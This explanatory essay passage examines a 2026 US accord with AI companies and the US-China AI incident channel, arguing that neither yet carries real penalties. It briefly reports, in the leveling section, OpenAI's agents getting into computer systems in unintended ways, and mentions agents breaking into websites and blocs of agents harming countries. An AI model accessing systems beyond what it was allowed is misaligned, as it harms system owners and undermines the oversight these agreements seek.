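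The companies hadn't had to deliver much by early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes a December 3 meeting that set dates for some of the commitments. The companies agreed to do three things by December 31: form their internal teams, hire auditors, and announce how they would put technical controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. None of the published milestones concerned the pace of development, which was the main concern of the letter and of Amodei.

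The United States and China also made some progress, after a poor start. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated it as theoretical and turned to export controls. Later that year, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. They then showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

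In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Both the White House, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and China's state news agency Xinhua, in *Urgent* (2026), mention the channel. The channel matters because a bloc could run in both countries, and people in one might see only part of what it was doing.

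Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. But each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. They would probably also need technical staff. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The next round of talks was due on November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but its outcome is unclear.

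Trump and Xi also agreed in November that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check whether the other was complying.

### Early leveling, or statements without sanctions?

The optimistic view is that the accord could be the start of leveling. In Boehm's account, leveling begins with agreeing on what counts as an offense, and the accord does something like this. Six companies, most of them competitors, have agreed with a government that models shouldn't get into computer systems in unintended ways, which is what OpenAI's agents did in July. They have also accepted dates by which outsiders can see whether they kept their promises. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that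 the accord allows for its measures to become law later.

China's change of attitude is also encouraging. Two years after its officials treated runaway AI as a theoretical worry, it agreed to a channel for warning the United States, its main rival, about AI incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he also expected the countries to share ways of testing models before release. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, but he still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

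The pessimistic view is that leveling needs a penalty that hurts, and these agreements don't contain one. The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it, and each company can choose its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In the example of the ten companies, the accord is like a promise to stop with a fine of zero, so each company still gains 4 by carrying on. A damaging audit could act as a penalty if customers heard about it, but the accord's oversight mostly keeps such reports inside the company.

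The strongest measures governments took in 2026 were also unilateral. The United States applied export controls to its own companies' models and restricted China's access to chips. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. In the same week, the United States and China agreed to keep people in charge of military AI, and the United States tightened its limits on China's computing power. Governments can act forcefully on AI, but it is much less clear that they would act together, especially if a bloc of agents were harming one country more than the other.

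The record up to early December supports the pessimists. People had agreed on some offenses and dates, but nobody had used the accord or the channel to stop an AI agent. The accord will face a harder test when an auditor finds a serious fault in a profitable model, because the company will have to decide whether to withdraw the model while its competitors keep selling theirs.
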